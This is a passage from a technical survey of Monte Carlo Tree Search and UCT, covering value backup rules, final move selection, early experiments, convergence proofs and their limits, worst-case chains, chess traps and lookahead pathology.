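After eight iterations, A's average is 0.70, although A is worth 0.9 if the best move follows. The average is lower because one of A's four visits went to A2. If the program had passed the value of the best leaf up the tree instead of averaging, it would have had the correct value for A from iteration 5 on.

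That works only because the leaves in the example return exact rewards. When results are noisy, the highest estimate is often highest by luck. Suppose a node has ten actions, and each wins a rollout with probability 0.5. After one rollout per action, the chance that at least one has won is 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the maximum estimate is almost always 1 even though the true value is 0.5. The same bias appears when a search over text keeps the highest of many noisy scores.

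Coulom measured both errors in Crazy Stone. He took 1,500 positions from the program's games against itself and ran 2¹⁹ simulations (about 524,000) from each. Each time the number of simulations doubled, he calculated the position's value in several ways from the data so far and compared each result with a reference value from twice as many simulations. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in points of Go score, with the average error, or bias, in brackets. The last column shows the results for his own mixed rule.

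| Simulations | Average | Maximum | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.44 (−3.32) | 41.70 (+37.00) | 5.29 (−1.43) |
| 512 | 7.56 (−5.84) | 14.90 (+12.70) | 4.08 (−1.70) |
| 8,192 | 2.23 (−0.62) | 2.78 (+1.47) | 1.85 (+0.32) |
| 65,536 | 2.03 (−0.50) | 1.83 (+0.23) | 1.70 (+0.01) |
| 262,144 | 1.85 (−0.58) | 1.49 (+0.25) | 1.39 (−0.02) |

At 128 simulations, the maximum is 37 points too high on a board with 81 points in total. A 9×9 position can have around 80 legal moves, so most moves have had only one or two random games, and the maximum selects the move with the luckiest results. The average is about 3 points too low. Its error grows until 512 simulations, probably because the search has found better moves by then, but many of the recorded games still come from worse ones. The maximum improves much faster and is more accurate than the average by 65,536 simulations.

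Coulom also tried taking the value of the most-played move instead of the highest-valued one. This helped very little at first, and the error at 128 simulations was 39.60 points.

His mixed rule starts near the average and moves towards the value of the leading move as evidence accumulates. In its basic form, the value of a node is

(n·v + w·m) / (n + w),

where v is the value of the most-played move, n is the number of games it has had, m is the average of all games through the node, and w is the weight of that average. On the 9×9 board, w is 162 until the node has had 1,296 games, and from then on it is one eighth of the number of games.

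If a node has had 100 games and its leading move has had 10 of them, that move gets 10/172 of the weight, or 6%. If it has had 400 of 1,000 games, it gets 71%. Its weight never exceeds eight ninths, even if every game goes to that move. Coulom added exceptions for nodes where the average is higher than the leading move's value, which can happen because values drift.

The mixed rule has the smallest error in nearly every row of Coulom's data, but the comparison is biased in its favour. Coulom used the mixed rule to calculate the reference values, and he had tuned it so that its estimate would match the one it gives after twice as many simulations. This bias is far too small to explain the difference between the average and the maximum at low simulation counts.

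A better estimate of a position also doesn't guarantee better play. According to Chaslot, a later version of Crazy Stone dropped the mixed rule and went back to the plain average, which gave better results. Chaslot also tried a rule that gave more weight to the best moves. It estimated positions better than the maximum did, but a program using it played worse than one using the plain average. Since 2007, the vast majority of programs have used the average.

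The plain average works as well as it does because UCT samples promising actions more often. Wang and Gelly describe a node's value as a smoothed maximum. An action that is clearly better gets most of the visits and dominates the average, but if two actions are close or there is little evidence, the visits are spread out and the value is closer to an evenly weighted average over the actions.

Later work returned to the middle ground. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) proposes the power mean,

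V(s) = (Σ (N(s, a)/N(s)) · Q(s, a)^p)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over all actions and values must not be negative. With p = 1 this is the plain average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. For node A after eight iterations, it gives 0.70 with p = 1, 0.78 with p = 2 and 0.84 with p = 4. Tran and colleagues use the same formula. They also change what an action learns from an iteration. In UCT it receives the return of that one sequence, while in their version it receives the reward plus γ times the current value of the next node, which already summarises all earlier visits there.

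The maximum is safe at any number of visits when the program has reached the end of the game and knows the result for certain. MCTS-Solver, which Chaslot describes, marks such positions as proven wins or losses. A position is a proven win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a proven loss for the opponent, and a proven loss only if every move leads to a proven win for the opponent. All other positions keep their averages. In the board game Lines of Action, a program with this addition scored 65% against one that used only averages.

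### Stopping and choosing an action

The program can stop after a fixed time or number of iterations, or when memory is full. Like Crazy Stone, it has a move ready at any moment. Wang and Gelly contrast this with minimax search, where a program that runs out of time may not have examined some of the first moves. After the program acts and observes the result, it starts a new search from the new state and can keep the part of the old tree that still applies.

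No single rule for choosing the final action has become standard. Kocsis and Szepesvári's pseudocode makes the obvious choice and returns the action with the highest average, while Chaslot and colleagues play the action with the most visits. In *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, Feldman and Domshlak (2012) observe that some programs choose the action with the highest average plus bonus. This is hard to justify, since the bonus is larger for actions that have been tried less often. Browne and colleagues describe UCT as returning the most-visited action, but their pseudocode returns the one with the highest average.

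The two rules usually agree. In the worked example, both choose B if the program stops after iteration 5 and A if it stops after iteration 7. After iteration 8, A has the higher average, but A and B are tied at four visits each.

A few lucky results can give a move a high average, but a move gets many visits only if its average stays high. However, the visit count reacts slowly. If the search finds a strong reply to the leading move only late in the run, that move's average falls at once, but it may remain the most-visited move for a long time.

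Some programs avoid the problem by continuing the search until one action has both the most visits and the highest average reward. Browne and colleagues report that this change raised the Go program Erica's win rate against GNU Go from 47% to 55%. Another option is to choose the action with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average reward minus a margin that shrinks as the number of visits grows.

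Chaslot compared all four rules in the Go program Mango. He found no significant difference between them when there were enough simulations per move. With less than about a second per move, choosing the move with the highest average was significantly weaker than the other rules, as one would expect if luck matters most when there are few trials. Choosing the most-visited move is therefore a sensible default for short searches, though Tran and colleagues still use the highest average in 2026.

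### The first tests: artificial games

Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on two problems for which they could calculate the correct answer. The first was a family of artificial two-player games called P-games. Every move has a hidden value, drawn at random between 0 and 127 for the first player and between −127 and 0 for the second. At the end of the game, the program adds up the values of the moves played. The first player wins if the sum is positive, and the second wins if it is negative. The design imitates games like Go, where the players count points on the final board.

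"Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning" compares UCT with three other methods. Plain Monte Carlo chooses all moves at random and averages the results. A variant of it passes minimax values up the tree instead of averages. Alpha–beta search, the standard method in chess programs, computes the exact minimax value but skips branches that cannot affect it. For example, if Black already has a move worth 5 and one White reply holds another move to 3, the search can skip White's other replies to that second move. In a tree with B moves per turn and D turns, this reduces the number of leaves examined from B^D to about B^(D/2) in the best case.

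The main comparison used trees with two moves per turn and 20 turns (about a million leaves) and trees with eight moves per turn and eight turns (about 17 million). For each method, Kocsis and Szepesvári measured the failure rate, meaning how often it chose a wrong move when stopped after a given number of iterations. They averaged over 200 trees with 200 runs on each. If alpha–beta had not finished, they assumed it picked a move at random. Letting it pick the best-looking move so far made no difference.

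UCT's failure rate fell to zero after about as many leaves as alpha–beta needed to finish. UCT could be faster than alpha–beta if a small failure rate is acceptable. Plain Monte Carlo levelled off at a substantial failure rate, because more random games only give a more precise estimate of how well a move does in random play. The variant with minimax values did even worse than plain Monte Carlo over the range tested, although it would eventually find the correct move. This agrees with Coulom's finding that the maximum is a poor estimate from few samples.

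They then varied the size of the trees, with 4 to 20 turns in one series and two to eight moves per turn in the other. The number of iterations that UCT needed grew roughly in line with B^(D/2), as it did for alpha–beta. For the two large trees above, B^(D/2) is 1,024 and 4,096. The experiment shows only that the number of iterations grows at about the same rate as B^(D/2), and the actual number can be many times larger.

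P-games favour any method that averages results, because a high-value move adds to the final sum whatever happens later and so improves the results of random games too. Real games are often less favourable. Ramanujan and others, cited by Browne and colleagues, found that UCT does poorly where a natural-looking move can lose within a few turns. Such traps are common in chess but rarer in Go.

### The sailing problem

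In the second test, a boat has to cross a grid at the lowest total cost while the wind changes at random. It can move to any neighbouring square except directly into the wind, which leaves seven actions, and each move has a cost between 1 and 8.6 that depends on the wind's direction. A state consists of the boat's position, one of eight wind directions and one of three values for the boat's tack, so a 40 × 40 grid has 38,400 states. This is few enough to calculate the best action in every state and measure how far a program's choice falls short of it.

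Kocsis and Szepesvári gave UCT an evaluation function here instead of using rollouts. The function returned the exact value of each state, changed at random by up to 10%. A simulated trip ended at each state with probability 1/n, where n is the number of visits to that state. Trips therefore stopped early in unfamiliar parts of the tree and went deeper in parts the search had visited often.

Kocsis and Szepesvári compared UCT with two earlier planning methods, ARTDP and PG-ID. ARTDP improves a stored table of state values through simulated trips, and it started from the same approximate values. PG-ID is a sampling search by Péret and Garcia that looks further ahead in stages. They counted the simulator calls each method needed to bring its average error over 1,000 random states below 0.1, on grids from 2 × 2 to 40 × 40. UCT needed significantly fewer calls than either, which let it solve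 much larger grids. When Kocsis and Szepesvári replaced UCB1 with Boltzmann exploration in their search, it performed significantly worse on their test problems.

The evaluation function was always within 10% of the true value, which is much better than anything available for a hard problem, so the search had fairly little to correct. The sailing result therefore supports UCT's way of distributing samples but provides no evidence about random rollouts.

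### The bonus in the experiments

In neither experiment did Kocsis and Szepesvári use the bonus from their theorem, which is UCB1's bonus multiplied by the number of steps D. For the P-games they used

(ln t / s)^((D + d)/(2D + d)),

where t is the number of visits to the node, s is the number of times the program has taken the action, D is the estimated number of moves left in the game, and d is the depth of the node in the tree. At the root, d is 0 and the exponent is one half, so the bonus is √(ln t / s). Further down, the exponent grows and the bonus shrinks for any action that has had more than ln t trials. With 1,000 visits to the node and 100 to the action, the bonus is 0.26 at the root. It is 0.17 at a node ten moves down with ten moves to go. Kocsis and Szepesvári argue that less exploration is natural deep in the tree, because values settle faster when the game involves no chance.

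In the sailing problem, "Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning" multiplies the UCB1 bonus by 10 and calls this a heuristic. It adds that the multiplier should be an upper limit on the total reward. But 10 is too small for the largest grids, where crossing 40 squares takes at least 39 moves at a cost of at least 1 each. The paper's theorem also doesn't cover problems like this one, where a trip has no fixed length. The good results therefore came from versions of UCT that explored less than the proof requires.

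Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, reran the sailing problem with many values of the multiplier, and UCT's results varied widely. They also tested two variants that change only how actions are selected at the root. One takes the current best action half of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The other replaces ln N in the bonus with √N, which grows faster and so increases exploration. UCT did worse than the √N variant at every setting, and worse than the half-and-half variant at all but a small range of settings. Both variants were also much less sensitive to the multiplier.

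Their explanation matches Coulom's objection to bandit rules, which is that only the final choice matters. Once the best action at the root is clear, further trials of it are largely wasted. Deeper in the tree, concentrating on the best action is more useful, because the value estimates of the nodes above depend on its value.

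## How many iterations UCT needs

Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem is that UCT almost certainly chooses the best action at the root if it runs for long enough. The proof has a gap, which later authors closed for a version of UCT with a larger exploration bonus. Neither result gives a practical limit on how many iterations UCT needs. On one simple problem, it needs more iterations than any computer could run, and in chess it misses losses that a shallow exhaustive search finds.

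### The theorem of 2006

The theorem covers problems with D steps, K actions in every state and rewards between 0 and 1. It multiplies UCB1's bonus by D. After n iterations:

- The expected average reward at the root differs from the best achievable value by at most a constant times (ln n)/n.
- The chance that the action with the highest average is the wrong one is at most a constant times n^−c, for some positive c.

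The first rate comes from counting visits to the worse actions. If about ln n of a node's n visits go to those actions, they supply only (ln n)/n of the rewards in its average. Leaving constants aside, that is 0.7% after 1,000 visits and 0.0014% after a million.

Because rewards inside a tree drift, Kocsis and Szepesvári replaced UCB1's assumption of fixed distributions with two "drift conditions" on each action at a node. First, the action's expected average reward must converge to a limit. Second, after s trials of the action in t visits to the node, the probability that its average reward is above that limit by more than 2C√(ln t / s) must be at most t⁻⁴, where C is a constant that allows for the drift. The same bound applies to averages below the limit.

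The proof then works from the leaves upwards:

1. At the last level of choice, rewards are independent draws from fixed distributions. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the drift conditions, as it does for UCB1.
2. One level up, the reward of an action is whatever the search below it collects. That search gives its worse actions only about ln n trials, so its average approaches the value of its best action. This gives the first condition.
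3. The average below also stays close to its expected value, which gives the second condition.
4. The same argument applies at the next level, and so on up to the root.

At a node that meets the conditions, a worse action with gap Δ gets at most 64C² ln n / Δ² + 2N₀ + π²/3 trials on average. This has the same form as the UCB1 guarantee apart from the 2N₀ term, where N₀ is the number of trials after which an action's remaining drift is at most half its bonus. N₀ must be finite for the theorem to hold, but it can be enormous.

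The second rate can also be very slow. Its exponent c is (ρ/2)(Δ/36)², where Δ is the smallest gap at the root and ρ is an unspecified positive constant. With a gap of 0.1 and ρ = 1, halving the bound on the chance of a wrong choice takes 2^259,200 times as many iterations.

### The gap in the proof

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the third step fails. In the longer version of the 2006 paper, that step relies on a lemma about conditionally independent random variables. The rewards in a tree are not conditionally independent, because the program chooses each action based on earlier results.

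A better proof of the same step is unlikely to exist. The step requires regret to concentrate exponentially, meaning the chance of a large deviation from the expected regret shrinks exponentially. Shah and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showing that UCB1-type rules lack this property even in an ordinary bandit problem with fixed distributions. Salomon and Audibert extended the result in 2011 to every rule that isn't given the number of trials in advance.

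For example, suppose the better of two options gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while the other always gives 0.5. The better option gives 0 on each of its first s trials with probability 0.4^s. Its average is then 0 and its bonus is √(2 ln t / s), so UCB1 will not try it again before the bonus exceeds 0.5, which requires t > e^(s/8). For s = 80, UCB1 tries the better option at most 80 times in about 22,000 trials.

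The chance of this is only about 10⁻³², but it falls only as about t^−7.3, where t is the length of the run. Doubling the run therefore divides the chance by about 160, whereas under exponential concentration it would square it. A parent node in a search tree would need a bonus large enough to cover such events below it, but the logarithmic bonus is derived for rewards whose large errors are much rarer.

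*POLY-HOOT*, a 2020 paper on planning in continuous spaces, likewise calls the concentration assumption of 2006 unrealistic.

### A larger bonus

Shah and colleagues start from a weaker condition that can still hold when passed from one level of the tree to the level above. Let μ be an action's limiting value. The probability that the action's total reward over n trials exceeds nμ by at least n^η · z must be at most β/z^ξ, and the same bound must hold for the probability that it falls short of nμ by at least that amount. Here β, ξ and η are constants, with 1/2 ≤ η < 1.

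The bonus follows in the same way as for UCB1. Set the failure probability to t^−α, solve for the margin, and divide by the number of trials s:

β^(1/ξ) · t^(α/ξ) / s^(1−η).

With η = 1/2 and the smallest ratio α/ξ that the proof allows, this is a constant times t^(1/4)/√s.

They proved that a search with this kind of bonus to a fixed depth H estimates the root's value with an expected error of at most

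γ^H ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)),

where ε₀ is the largest error of the value estimates at the leaves. More iterations shrink only the second term. The first depends on the depth and on the quality of the leaf estimates: with a discount factor of 0.9, a search 20 steps deep reduces the leaf error to 12% of its size.

The error falls more slowly than the (ln n)/n of the original theorem because the new bonus leads to more exploration. Suppose a node has a million visits and one of its actions trails the leader by 0.5. If we ignore the leader's own bonus, UCB1's bonus for the trailing action falls to 0.5 after about 110 trials of that action, while the new bonus, t^(1/4)/√s, takes 4,000. In general, UCT tries a worse action on the order of √n times, so those trials make up about 1/√n of the average.

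The proof also requires a larger exponent α at each deeper level. The exponent has to exceed 2 at the top level, 9 at the second, 37 at the third and 611,000 at the tenth. The constant hidden in O(n^(−1/2)) depends on these exponents and on the gaps between actions, so the theorem does not give the number of iterations a search needs.

Shah and colleagues assumed that each action always leads to the same next state. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues extended the result to random transitions with fixed probabilities in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025). They split each step into a choice by the bonus rule and a random draw of the next state. The draws are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the number of visits to each next state can differ from its expected value. The random step increases β but leaves the exponents η and ξ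 unchanged. For rewards between −1 and 1, this multiplies the bonus by roughly 2K′, where K′ is the number of possible next states.

Cömer and colleagues suggest that a user who can estimate the gap in value between the best two actions could calculate how many iterations a given accuracy needs. In practice, that gap is usually unknown until the search has run. In their experiment on a 4 × 4 grid called FrozenLake, regret fell and varied less between ten runs as the number of iterations grew. The experiment illustrates the theorem but is too small to test the rates the theorem gives.

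Later papers extend the polynomial bonus. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) applies it to problems where the program cannot observe the state directly, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) applies it to an objective that penalises risk. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) builds on a 2024 convergence theorem by Dam and others for power-mean backups, which include the plain average as a special case.

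### A chain of slightly worse exits

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a problem on which UCT takes an extremely long time to find the best reward. The problem is a chain of D steps. Each step has two actions, one that exits and one that continues along the chain with no immediate reward. Exiting gives a reward of 1 − 1/D at the first step, 1 − 2/D at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing at every step gives a reward of 1. With D = 10, the exit rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on.

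The program has to keep exploring further along even though, until it reaches the end, everything it finds there is worse than the exit in front of it.

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected the original proof. The proof is simplest for a bonus of √(√t / s), which Coquelin and Munos had proposed as an improvement on UCB1's. This equals t^(1/4)/√s, the form that Shah and colleagues later arrived at.

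Let m_d be the number of iterations so far that have continued at least d times, so m₀ counts all of them. On the first iteration to reach the end of the chain, "continue" must score at least as high as "exit" at every node.

1. After d − 1 continuations, the exit pays exactly 1 − d/D. Everything found beyond that point has paid at most 1 − (d + 1)/D, so the average for continuing trails by at least 1/D. Its bonus has to make up the difference: √(√m_{d−1} / m_d) ≥ 1/D. Rearranging gives m_{d−1} ≥ (m_d / D²)².
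2. Moving one step towards the root therefore roughly squares the required number of visits, but only where m_d is already above D⁴. Below that, dividing by D² cancels the gain from squaring.
3. Near the far end of the chain, a simpler fact is enough. Continuing has the lower average, so it can win only if its bonus is larger, which means that it has had no more visits than the exit. Hence m_{d−1} ≥ 2m_d. Counting back from the far end, the visits at least double at every step until they pass 2D⁴.
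4. This leaves k = ⌊D − 2 − 4 log₂ D⌋ steps on which the squaring takes effect, and the total is at least 2^(2^k).

For D = 32, k is 10 and the bound is 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸ iterations. The tree has 2³² leaves, about 4.3 billion, which a computer could check one by one.

Coquelin and Munos started the squaring at the far end, where the node has had only two visits. They also added the exponents of D as 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, but repeated squaring produces 1 + 2 + 4 and so on. For D = 20 they got 10^156,837 iterations, whereas the corrected formula gives no useful bound at that depth. The corrected formula first exceeds the number of leaves at D = 26. At D = 25 it gives 65,536, but applying the two inequalities one level at a time gives a tighter bound of about 2.8 × 10¹².

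Plain UCT does even worse on long chains. With its logarithmic bonus, the first step becomes √(2 ln m_{d−1} / m_d) ≥ 1/D, so

m_{d−1} ≥ exp(m_d / (2D²)).

Each step towards the root now takes the exponential of the previous number instead of its square. This starts once a node has had about 4D³ visits, which leaves ⌊D − 3 log₂ D − 3⌋ nested exponentials.

Orseau and Munos also analysed the selection rule of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Its bonus is proportional to the prior and to √t/(s + 1). If the prior gives both actions the same probability, so that the bonus is c√t/(s + 1), the bound is again 2^(2^k), with k = ⌊D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD)⌋. The squaring starts at about c²D² visits instead of D⁴, so this bound is larger than the one for √(√t / s).

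The table gives the bounds that follow from these formulas, with c = 2. (The worked examples printed in the paper do not match its own formulas.)

| Depth D | Leaves in the tree | Bonus √(√t / s) | AlphaZero's rule | Plain UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | no useful bound | 2^32 | e^32, about 8 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 1 million | no useful bound | 2^256 | 4 nested exponentials |
| 26 | 67 million | 2^32 | 2^8,192 | 8 nested exponentials |
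| 32 | 4.3 billion | 2^1,024 | 2^524,288 | 14 nested exponentials |

This is consistent with the convergence theorems. They describe how the error falls as n grows on a fixed problem, but they don't limit how the time before that decline begins depends on D. Coquelin and Munos call this period the "transitory phase". In the 2006 theorem, it is hidden in N₀.

UCT can need more iterations than the tree has leaves only because it visits the same leaves repeatedly. On the chain, these repeat visits provide no new information, since an exit returns the same reward every time. A program that marks finished states and never returns to them would take each exit once and reach the end of a 32-step chain on its 33rd iteration. Orseau and Munos acknowledge that their bounds do not apply to such programs. To rule out this shortcut, they suggest replacing the exits with infinite subtrees, so that no branch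 is finished. Noisy rewards would also make the shortcut unsafe, because a single visit would not be enough to determine a leaf's value.

### Ways around the chain

Coquelin and Munos proposed two safer rules. The first multiplies the bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of levels below the node, which makes the score a true upper limit on the node's value. This rule avoids UCT's worst case, but it samples almost uniformly for a number of iterations exponential in D, even if one half of the tree contains only zeros and the other only ones. For D = 20, its guarantee limits the average loss to less than 1, the whole range of the rewards, only after more than 10¹⁷ iterations. The second rule, Flat-UCB, treats every leaf as a separate bandit option. Its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, but that limit is proportional to 2^D.

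*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) analyses a different kind of search method on the same chain. The exits mislead this method too, but it finds the end within (D + 1)2^D steps. For D = 32, that bound is about 140 billion steps, 33 times the number of leaves.

A search can also avoid the problem by choosing more randomly. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) ran UCT on the chain with D = 10, which is too short for the formulas above to give a bound. UCT still recommended the first exit, worth 0.9. Choosing at random reaches the end of this chain about once in 1,024 iterations.

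Painter and colleagues judge a search by its simple regret, the loss from the action it finally recommends. This is the criterion behind Coulom's objection to bandit rules. Their method, Boltzmann Tree Search, combines Boltzmann exploration with some uniformly random choices and backs up the maximum instead of the average. They proved that its expected simple regret is at most C·e^(−kn) for some positive C and k, whereas in the 2006 theorem the chance of a wrong choice falls only as a power of n. The constants again depend on the problem, and a reward that requires many particular choices in a row will still take a long time to find.

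Extra randomness can also change which action the search favors. An older method, MENTS, adds a bonus for keeping choices varied, and it quickly finds the end of the 10-step chain. But if the reward at the end is only 0.5, the best choice is the first exit, and MENTS with its standard setting still ranks continuing higher. It assigns continuing a value of 2.74, mostly because of the variety of later options, and exiting only 0.9.

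### Traps in chess

The chain is an artificial worst case, but chess has similar positions, where most continuations look harmless and one precise sequence decides the game. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a trap as a position in which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. In a level-k trap, the win takes at most k plies, where a ply is one move by one player. A minimax search that looks k + 1 plies ahead always detects the move that leads into the trap.

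Such moves are surprisingly common. Ramanujan and colleagues searched positions from 200 grandmaster games for traps up to level 5, after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies. After 47 plies, about 12% of the positions offered at least one move into a trap. In 200 games that mixed random moves with moves chosen by a chess program, the figure reached 15%.

They then gave UCT as many nodes as minimax needs to find the trap and compared the values it assigned to different moves. A value of −1 means a certain loss and +1 a certain win. The table shows one position for each level.

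| Trap level | UCT's best move | Minimax's best move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

The last column should contain −1 throughout. At level 5, UCT rates the losing move only 0.010 below its top-rated move. UCT might still play the right move, but its ratings provide almost no evidence for that choice.

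UCT may have visited the losing moves too rarely. To check this, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap, so that every iteration passed through it, and allowed ten times the nodes that minimax needs. At level 3, UCT recognised the trap and its estimate dropped quickly to −1. At level 5, the estimate stayed above −0.15, and in some cases even fifty times the nodes did not help. At level 7, some runs found the win after about five times minimax's effort, and several never found it.

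UCT searched too deep. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five plies deep, and in the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% on positions more than seven plies deep. The win was much closer to the root, but UCT followed lines that looked promising instead of checking every short line.

These experiments used random rollouts, which are poor at playing out a forced win. A second study, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012), replaced the rollouts with the evaluation function of GNU Chess. With 100 iterations, this version scored 85.5% against ordinary UCT with 10,000 iterations. Yet even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a minimax search that looked two plies ahead with the same evaluation function.

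The same study looked for "soft traps", in which the player loses a significant advantage rather than the game. Of 50 grandmaster games, 26 had at least one position where two-ply and eight-ply minimax searches disagreed significantly about the value of the best move.

To measure how long UCT takes to find a winning plan, Ramanujan and colleagues built artificial games with a choice of two moves each turn. Each game had a few critical decisions that the first player had to get right to be sure of winning. They counted the iterations until the root's value rose above 0.7 and stayed there.

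The time grew exponentially with the depth of the critical decisions. Each additional pair of plies before the first critical decision multiplied the time spent reaching it by about 2.37. The factor must be at least 2, because the opponent has two replies and the plan has to work against both. Examining every position would give a factor of 4. Problems with a single decision-maker are easier because the search can settle on one of several equally good moves, whereas an opponent keeps switching to the reply that the search has not yet refuted.

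Unlucky early samples slowed UCT further. In one set of games, the wrong first move looked better on average and the opponent's refutation of it lay deep in the tree, while the first player's winning plan was short. UCT needed 560 iterations if its first samples favoured the right move and 3,800 if they did not.

Averaging explains part of this delay. If a node has had N visits with average value v, lifting the average to a target τ takes another

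N(τ − v)/(1 − τ)

visits, even if every one of them returns a win worth 1. After 1,000 visits that averaged 0.2, reaching 0.7 takes 1,667 wins in a row. Backing up the maximum would avoid the delay but, as Coulom's data showed, makes the search easy to mislead with a few lucky results.

### When more iterations make decisions worse

UCT can be slow to improve, and in some games its choices get worse as it runs longer, as Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) found in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. Researchers discovered the same effect in minimax search around 1980.

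In these artificial games, every position is a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is losing, all moves lose. If the player is winning, one move always preserves the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. This rate ranges from 0, where every move preserves the win, to 1, where only one does.

For each combination of settings, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games of 50 plies. They compared how often UCT picked a winning first move after 10 iterations and after up to 100,000. At a critical rate of 1, more iterations lowered accuracy regardless of the number of moves per turn, the exploration constant or the type of evaluation. At 0.9, they lowered it mainly in games with many moves per turn and in searches with a large exploration constant. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

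A short calculation shows how this can happen even if UCT knows the true value of every position it adds to the tree. Let b be the number of moves per turn and r the critical rate. When a winning player moves at random, the chance of staying in a winning position is

q = 1 − r(1 − 1/b).

Of the positions immediately after a winning first move, 100% are wins for the first player, compared with 0% after a losing first move. Each further ply multiplies the difference between these percentages by q. With ten moves per turn and r = 1, q is 0.1, so four plies later the difference is 0.01 percentage points. A longer search averages over deeper positions, where the percentages are almost the same whether or not the first move was right. Ten iterations reach only positions close to the root, where the difference is still large.

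Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that the decline must occur at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant is at least √(N³/(2 ln N)) for a budget of N nodes. For 10,000 nodes that is about 233,000, which is so large that rewards hardly affect the search. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any sensible setting, and the reason to take the decline seriously is that it appeared in experiments at much smaller constants. The decline also complicates the advice that follows from the chain. More exploration helps UCT find a reward that looks unpromising at first, but in these games it spreads the search over positions that carry little information.

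It is not yet known whether UCT declines in this way in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess by using Stockfish, a strong chess program, to analyse about 20,000 positions for each of four settings. In 40–50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternative moves changed the outcome. Later in the game, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9, whereas the artificial games keep one rate throughout. UCT showed few signs of this decline in classical P-games, although only small ones fit in memory. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting UCT's accuracy against the number of iterations on the problem at hand before using it.

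### Why Go is kinder

UCT succeeded in Go before chess, and Ramanujan and colleagues point to how each game is won as the reason. The number of possible continuations cannot explain it, because Go has far more moves per turn than chess and much longer games. A chess game depends on one piece, the king, so it can end abruptly in one line of play while a neighbouring line continues for dozens of moves. In Go, the result depends on territory across the whole board, and a single move is unlikely to end the game.

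UCT values a move by averaging the results of the simulated games that follow it. If most continuations of a good Go move are fairly good, a sample of them is informative even when the simulated play is poor. In a chess trap, one continuation is disastrous and the others are ordinary, so the average looks ordinary until the search has concentrated on the disastrous one.

Coquelin and Munos expressed a similar idea as a smoothness assumption, which says that every leaf below a good node is worth within δ of the node's best leaf. The node's average reward then lies within δ of its true value, apart from sampling error, whichever leaves the search has visited. Their Bandit Algorithm for Smooth Trees uses this to abandon poor branches without examining all their leaves. The chain violates the assumption badly, because the branch containing the best reward also contains an exit that gives no reward.

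The critical rate leads to the same conclusion. With 200 moves per turn and a rate of 0.1, the difference between a winning and a losing first move shrinks by only about 10% per ply. With 37 moves and a rate of 0.9, roughly as in the sharper chess positions, the difference falls to an eighth of its size with every ply.

However, the evidence about Go is indirect. Ramanujan and colleagues counted traps in chess and inferred from the rules of Go that traps would be rare in that game. Nguyen and Ramanujan measured critical rates in chess and Othello but not in Go. The chess experiments also show that UCT is weak only compared with a good alternative. When neither side had an evaluation function and both used random rollouts, UCT scored 94% against a four-ply minimax search with roughly the same number of nodes, and 96% against a six-ply search.

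## Adjusting the selection rule

UCB1 works for any problem with rewards between 0 and 1 because it assumes almost nothing about the actions, but this also means it needs more iterations. A program with only a few dozen iterations, or with hundreds of actions to choose from, usually does better with a rule that uses more information or explores less. Each change below addresses a particular difficulty, and several can be combined.

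### A bonus that outweighs the rewards

Suppose a node has had 32 visits, 8 of them to one action. UCB1's bonus for that action is √(2 ln 32 / 8) = 0.93, which is nearly the full range of the rewards, so the average rewards have little influence on selection. If four actions are worth 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the best one gets about 11 of the 32 visits and the others about 7 each, assuming as before that UCB1 keeps the scores level. If we multiply the bonus by c = 0.2, the best action gets about 23 visits and the others about 3 each.

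The effect of the constant c depends on the scale of the rewards. If the lowest and highest possible rewards are known, the program can rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest and dividing by the difference. Otherwise it can use the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. MuZero, a DeepMind successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game, does this on Atari video games, whose scores differ enormously in size (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022, *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*). This method spreads values between 0.50 and 0.52 over the whole range from 0 to 1, but it also magnifies noise. When the tree contains only two different values, one becomes 0 and the other 1, however close they were.

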